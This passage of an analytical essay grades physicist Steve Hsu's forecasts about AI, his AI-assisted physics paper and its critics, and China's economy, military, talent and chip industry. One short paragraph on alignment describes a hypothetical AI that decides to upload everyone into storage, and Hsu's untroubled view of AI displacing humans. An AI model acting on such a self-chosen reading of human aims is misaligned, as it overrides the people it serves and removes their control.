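His skepticism that people can understand how neural networks work has held up much better. In the May 2020 post, Hsu pointed out that anyone with access to AlphaGo's network could write out all of its millions of numbers and still not know how it plays. He wrote that what people call understanding or intuition is spread throughout the network and may always remain hidden there. He thought the same was true of the human brain.

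This forecast has been right so far, although no finite amount of time can confirm "always." Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, can now identify some of the concepts a language model represents and trace parts of its computation, but they still cannot fully explain how a large model arrives at its answers. Hsu also noticed that people can learn from a machine they don't understand, since studying the games of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, had considerably advanced human strategy in chess and Go.

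### Alignment and the future of science

By the time of the 2023 interview, Hsu had founded the startup Superfocus, and he said that working with LLMs every day had changed his expectations about AI. He now found it plausible that "relatively soon, in the next hundred years," people would hand over almost all science to artificial minds. The forecast is still open, and its time frame is very generous. Progress since then suggests that the handover, if it happens, could come much sooner.

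He also agreed with his interviewer that AI might advance faster than genomics. In 2015 he had argued that genomics could keep up, partly because ethical concerns would limit tinkering with a machine that had memories and a sense of free will. So far, developers retrain and replace their models with little restraint. Embryo selection still offers a gain of only a few IQ points, and a selected child would need decades to grow up and do research. AI has outpaced genomics, so the later forecast was right.

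Hsu was pessimistic about alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue human aims. He told The Latecomer that he didn't think it was solvable "in a rigorous sense." He said that training a network with a trillion connections is a little like evolving a brain, and that nobody can fully predict how the result will behave. Even a machine built to value human flourishing might interpret the goal strangely, for instance by deciding that it would be kindest to upload everyone into storage until it had worked out what flourishing meant.

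Nobody has found a rigorous solution, which is consistent with this forecast. But rigor is a high bar, since engineers rely on many systems without proof of how they will behave. Hsu's argument leaves open whether less exact methods could make AI safe enough.

Hsu was also less troubled by the prospect of failure than many who share his view of the problem. He described future AIs as "our descendants" and wondered how long "ape-like things" needed to persist.

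### The physics paper that began with GPT-5

In late 2025 Hsu offered his own research as evidence of what AI could do. He wrote in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that he had probably published the first theoretical physics article whose main idea came from an AI. The article, *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025), appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Physics Letters B.

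Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that the rule for how a system changes doesn't depend on the system's state. In 1989 Steven Weinberg explored a nonlinear version, and Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski soon showed that it would allow signals to travel faster than light. Hsu co-wrote a paper on a related problem in 2014 and later tested how well several AI models understood it. GPT-5 summarized the paper and suggested approaching the problem with an old formulation of quantum field theory by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger.

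Relativity allows many ways of slicing spacetime into successive moments, and a consistent theory should give the same results for all of them. In the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach, a physicist can push a slice forward at one point at a time. If x and y are too far apart for light to travel between them, pushing at x and then y must give the same state as pushing at y and then x. For a nonlinear theory this leads to the condition

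[H(x) + N_x, H(y) + N_y] + iħ(δ_y N_x − δ_x N_y) = 0

where H is the ordinary energy density and N_x is the extra, state-dependent term at x. The square brackets stand for the difference between applying two operators in one order and in the other. The second part is there because pushing the slice at y changes the state, which can change the extra term at x.

Hsu found that two kinds of nonlocal theory, in which the extra term at one point depends on the field elsewhere, failed the test. One was a recent model that David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran had designed to avoid faster-than-light influences. A local version of Weinberg's theory passed if operators at distant points commute, meaning the order in which they act makes no difference. Hsu argued that nonlinear evolution would eventually stop the operators from commuting, so Weinberg's theory would fail too.

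Oppenheim objected that the test detects the wrong thing. In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025), he showed that it rejects nonlocal theories even when they are linear, and accepts Weinberg's local theory, which Gisin and Polchinski had already ruled out. Gisin and Polchinski's argument depends on entanglement, which the test does not involve.

Suppose Alice and Bob share two entangled particles whose spins always point in opposite directions, and Bob's extra term is proportional to the average spin of his particle. At first that average is zero, so the term is too. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin pointing up, the spin of Bob's particle now points down, its average becomes −1, and the term instantly becomes nonzero, however far away he is.

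Lajos Diósi, a physicist in Budapest, went further in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026). He called the original paper's central claim incorrect and argued that a local nonlinear theory does satisfy the slicing condition. Faster-than-light signals arise only when someone measures entangled particles, so they don't show that the condition fails.

*Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (Diósi, 2026) backed this up in September with a more general proof. Once the starting state is fixed, the averages in Weinberg's extra term are ordinary numbers that change over time. The evolution from that state is then unitary, the standard kind in quantum mechanics, and unitary evolution preserves the commuting property that Hsu expected to break down. This seems decisive against Hsu's argument about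 Weinberg's theory, though it doesn't make the nonlocal models viable.

Kajuri was more sympathetic in *AI's First Physics Paper*. He thought the idea was neat and would have impressed him coming from a graduate student, and that the result on the Kaplan–Rajendran model might be the paper's most important. But he pointed to a 1994 paper by Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan, who found that evolution between arbitrary slices generally breaks down in realistic numbers of dimensions. If the breakdown also affects small changes to a slice, the whole approach may be ill-defined.

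Hsu replied that the 1994 result concerns the cumulative effect of many changes and is logically separate from his condition on small ones. Varadarajan disagreed, saying that small changes are ill-defined as well, and Hsu suggested that a version of the theory with finitely many degrees of freedom might avoid the problem. He also defended the test against Oppenheim, pointing out in a comment on Oppenheim's blog post that the Kaplan–Rajendran model fails the new conditions, "perhaps" because they are "more powerful than you think." That is a fair defense of part of the paper, but it doesn't answer the objection that the test misses Weinberg's theory.

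The episode also shows a weakness in his method. Hsu used one AI model to generate each step and another to check it, but a second model can miss the same errors as the first. When Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the finished paper, none of them found the flaw unprompted. Mathematicians can use a stricter check, formal proof systems such as Lean, in which a computer verifies every step. Hsu had himself warned, in The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea generated by GPT-5*, that AI was like a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss.

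Others questioned how Hsu had presented the work. In the paper's acknowledgements, he wrote that he had used AI "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work." He credited GPT-5 with the main idea elsewhere, but not there. Peter Woit dismissed the paper in a blog post titled *Theoretical Physics Slop* and noted that Hsu was now an AI entrepreneur with a motive to promote the idea that AI can do physics.

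Hsu's forecast about such work has held up better than the paper. He wrote that collaboration between people and AI would probably become standard in mathematics and physics in "the near future," and that models would increasingly resemble autonomous research agents. Harvard Gazette (2026) reported in February that the physicist Andrew Strominger had used OpenAI's models on a problem he had been stuck on about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. According to OpenAI, the problem involved a kind of gluon interaction that physicists had generally assumed to have zero probability.

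The forecast about collaboration was right but not especially bold. Oppenheim reported in December 2025 that most of his colleagues already used LLMs regularly. He used Claude to polish his own critique of Hsu's paper and to simulate a round of peer review, and Diósi thanked an AI assistant for helpful discussions.

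## Forecasts about China's technological rise

About 250 posts on Information Processing are labeled "China." Most pass on news or introduce a podcast guest, and only a handful contain a forecast precise enough to grade. Hsu's reasoning for those few hardly changed in twenty years: China has four times as many people as the United States and trains far more engineers, and a country adopting existing technology can grow faster than the countries that had to invent it.

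### Growth and the middle class

The earliest of these forecasts is also the most carefully worked out. In *Benchmarks in China development*, Hsu (2004) complained that people discussed China's middle class without defining it. He estimated that a group of 300 million Chinese with buying power similar to that in developed countries "could emerge by 2020".

He started from China's 2003 income of about $4,000 per person at purchasing-power parity (PPP), which compares currencies by what they buy at home. If China grew five percentage points a year faster than rich countries, its income relative to theirs would double in 14 years, to the equivalent of $8,000. He then assumed that a family at the 80th percentile earns twice the average. That gives $16,000, roughly the level of South Korea, Greece or Portugal at the time.

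A reader doubted that such a crowded country could keep growing this fast. Hsu conceded that unrest, bank failures or badly allocated investment might interfere, but thought 7 percent growth "for another decade or two" was realistic. He was right. By official figures, growth averaged about 8 percent a year from 2005 through 2024, although it has recently been closer to 5. Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao (2023) put China's income per person at 25 percent of the US level, up from 6.6 percent in 1995. Hsu's assumptions imply about 23 percent for 2020.

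The forecast was partly right, but his assumption about inequality was less sound. An American household at the 80th percentile in 2003 earned about twice the median income but only one and a half times the average, which was the relevant figure for his calculation. China's official household survey for 2020 suggests a multiple of about 1.6 times the average. Someone at the bottom edge of China's top fifth therefore had about 40 percent of the average American income, a little less than the average Greek. The top fifth as a whole, about 280 million people, averaged just over 60 percent, more than the average in Portugal and less than in South Korea. Even these figures overstate their incomes, because Chinese households receive an unusually small share of GDP.

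Published counts of the middle class don't settle the matter because they depend heavily on the definition. CCAS's *China's National Bureau of Statistics Estimates Middle Class* gives an official count of nearly 400 million, which included households earning as little as $3,640 a year. A 2015 count by UBS and PricewaterhouseCoopers, based on wealth of $50,000 to $500,000, found 109 million.

Hsu's forecast that the yuan would rise until market exchange rates came closer to PPP was also partly right. In 2003 China's income was about three times as large at PPP as at market rates. By the IMF's 2025 estimates, about $41 trillion at PPP and $19 trillion at market rates, it is about twice as large. However, the yuan peaked against the dollar in early 2014. With US output at about $31 trillion, China's economy is a third larger than America's at PPP and more than a third smaller at market rates.

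A later forecast, about the digital yuan, failed. In September 2021 Hsu recommended an interview with the investor Louis Gave for its explanation of why this electronic currency, issued by China's central bank, "will break the technology record" for reaching a billion users. Hsu said he agreed with most of Gave's views. In November 2025, more than five years after trials began, the central bank counted 230 million personal wallets, whereas TikTok reached a billion users in about four years. Most Chinese shoppers already paid by phone through Alipay or WeChat and had little reason to switch.

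### Whether the catch-up will continue

In 2004 Hsu supported his growth assumption by pointing to Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, which had kept up a similar pace for decades. Economists who expect China to slow down cite the same countries but include the years after the boom. Productivity rises quickly while a country can borrow better methods from abroad, and more slowly once it has borrowed most of them.

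Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues fitted a growth model to this pattern and concluded that the US would probably be growing faster than China by 2043, and that Chinese income per person would level off at about 44 percent of the American level around 2100. *Neoclassical China*, a later paper, lowers the 44 percent estimate to 38 percent because China's productivity catch-up has slowed sharply in recent years.

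The UN's central population projection makes the contrast starker, with China shrinking to about 630 million people by 2100, against 420 million Americans. With 1.5 times as many people and 38 percent of the income per person, China would produce 57 percent as much as the United States. The Lowy Institute's *Revising down the rise of China* also forecasts a long slowdown and attributes it to past population policy, dependence on investment and weakening productivity. The property slump that began in 2021 reflects the badly allocated investment that Hsu had listed as a risk.

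In *Robert Atkinson on US-China Competition and Industrial Policy*, a May 2020 episode of Hsu's podcast Manifold, Atkinson, who runs a Washington think tank, predicted the slowdown in Chinese growth and said it would happen whatever the US did. Hsu mostly asked questions. He expected China to spend the coming decades trying to pull countries such as South Korea out of any American economic coalition, but he didn't predict an outcome that could be graded.

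### Military strength

Hsu uses PPP to argue that China's military is stronger than its budget suggests. He wrote in August 2022 that a dollar of Chinese defense spending buys more than a dollar of American spending because China makes nearly all its own weapons. He concluded that China could already outbuild the US in a five-year arms race. He also thought that Chinese missiles might be able to keep the US Navy away from Taiwan, but most of these claims can't be tested without a war.

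His estimate of China's nuclear arsenal is easier to check. Hsu wrote that China "may already have ~1000 warheads (if not now, in a few years)." He dismissed American estimates as unreliable because they had barely changed in thirty years. But the Pentagon had already changed its outlook in November 2021, when it forecast at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and still expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030. Hsu was right that a large buildup was under way, but on these figures, which he would presumably dispute, his timing was wrong.

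In the same post, he said he didn't believe China had near-term plans to invade Taiwan. More than four years later, China has not invaded, which fits his view but is only weak evidence about its plans.

### Scientists and engineers

Hsu made his boldest forecast about talent in an October 2022 post about the SAT scores of Michigan high-school students. He wrote that "in a decade or two" China's highly skilled technical workforce "could be 10x as large as that of the US" and about as large as the rest of the world's combined.

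Hsu multiplied three advantages he saw China having over the United States. China has about four times as many people. He thought its students did about as well on international tests as Asian American students, who reached the top SAT band in Michigan about six times as often as white students. A larger share of Chinese students also choose technical degrees.

The second step is weak. Many Asian American students are children of immigrants whom the US admitted because of their education, and Hsu himself cited selective immigration in December 2023 to help explain American test results. China's scores in the 2018 round of PISA, the main international test, came from only four of its richest provinces and cities.

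Timing is also a problem, because Hsu's tenfold estimate was for new talent and a workforce contains about forty years of graduates. If China produced three times as many top engineers as the US for twenty years and then ten times as many for the next twenty, its workforce of top engineers would be about six and a half times as large. Immigration narrows the gap further since, as Hsu often points out, many engineers who design American chips were born in China.

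China's low birth rate hardly affects this forecast, because nearly everyone who will be a working engineer in 2042 has already been born. The forecast will remain unresolved until then.

Research output is better evidence for the direction of the claim than for its size. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy reported in 2022 that China produced 27 percent of the most-cited 1 percent of papers in 2018–2020, just ahead of the US at 25 percent. Citation counts also favor a large research community whose members cite one another.

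Hsu distinguishes catching up with the leaders from overtaking them. He said in 2023 that "catching up is easier than innovating" and left open whether China could advance the frontier as fast as Americans do. China has gone beyond catching up in electric cars. In November 2023, Hsu wrote that the "tipping point" for electric cars had arrived in China. He gave no figures to check this against, but by the following summer plug-in cars made up more than half of monthly car sales there.

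### Chips and export controls

Hsu was much less sure about semiconductors at first. During the global chip shortage, he recorded a podcast with Jon Y, who makes videos about Asian technology, and said he was "of two minds." China had plenty of money and skilled people, but few industries were as competitive, and the most advanced manufacturing equipment had taken others about twenty years to develop. Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan’s “Silicon Shield”* (2022) estimated that Chinese firms produced only about 6 percent of the chips the country's electronics industry needed.

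In October 2022 the US restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Less than a year later Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with a 7-nanometer main chip apparently made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. This surprised Hsu and changed his tone. In a September 2023 podcast with the technology analyst TP Huang, he argued that the controls might be helping China.

His reasoning came from running startups. He said a small company can often match a large one's product, but customers won't risk buying from it. American sanctions removed that obstacle by leaving Chinese chipmakers with no other supplier. Huang gave the example of a new SMIC factory where engineers wanted American equipment because 90 percent of the chips it made worked, compared with 75 percent on Chinese machines. Management insisted on the Chinese machines for fear of sanctions, which gave the Chinese toolmakers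 a customer to learn from.

Before the 2022 controls, Fuller (2021) made a similar point in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*. He argued that the wider the sanctions, the more willing companies would be to cooperate with China's efforts. But he also judged China very weak in manufacturing equipment and chip-design software.

Hsu accepted one serious limit on China's chipmaking, its lack of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. These machines print with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The US has kept China from buying the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines made by the Dutch company ASML, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses an older kind and prints each fine layer in several passes, which adds cost and defects. Hsu correctly expected China to be stuck with the older machines for "at least a few years." Reuters reported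 in December 2025 that China had a prototype EUV machine, but that it had not yet made a working chip.

Huawei is now trying to get around the limit by stacking circuits on top of one another. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* notes that the idea is fifty years old and has made little progress because of cost and heat.

Hsu has so far been wrong about the damage to American companies. He warned that the controls could "potentially destroy" the share prices of Qualcomm, Applied Materials and Lam Research. All three were well above their September 2023 prices by the end of 2025, and Lam's had more than doubled.

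### Computing capacity and Chinese AI

In the same podcast Hsu predicted that even if the US cut China off from Nvidia's chips completely, the pace of Chinese AI development "would not be hampered by that much." He said a cutoff could hurt for a year or two, but he didn't see it mattering beyond that. His prediction was conditional on SMIC being able to make 7-nanometer chips at scale. That same month SemiAnalysis' *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* called it "abundantly clear" that the controls were failing.

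The condition was harder to meet than Hsu and Huang thought. Huang said, and Hsu agreed, that AI would take few of SMIC's silicon wafers because China needed several hundred million phone chips but "maybe a few hundred thousand GPUs," the processors used for AI. Nvidia now ships millions of AI chips a year.

AI chips are also much larger than phone chips, so each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random and a fraction Y of phone chips work, then the working fraction for a chip k times as large is

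Y^k

Huang guessed that about 70 percent of Huawei's phone chips worked. At the same defect rate, about 12 percent (0.7⁶) of AI chips six times the size would work. Each good AI chip would then use as much silicon as 36 good phone chips, so three million would use as much as 108 million phone chips. Manufacturers can use some faulty chips by switching off the defective parts, so the real difference is smaller but still large.

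The shortage shows in China's data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that one of the country's largest has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites doesn't give the national totals, but ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* also argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls are working. Its guest, Chris McGuire, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, which introduced the controls.

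Chinese AI models have done much better than the hardware gap would suggest. They are only months behind the best American models, and they lead among models whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese lab DeepSeek says Huawei chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). This is progress toward independence, although answering users' questions is less demanding than training a new model.

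The forecast cannot be judged yet, because neither the cutoff nor production on the necessary scale has happened. Chinese labs kept using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, and the US began requiring licenses for many such arrangements only on November 19, 2026. Their success so far is therefore poor evidence that they could manage without Nvidia.

The closest thing to a test of Hsu's forecast goes against him. More than three years after he made it, Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, apparently still expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).
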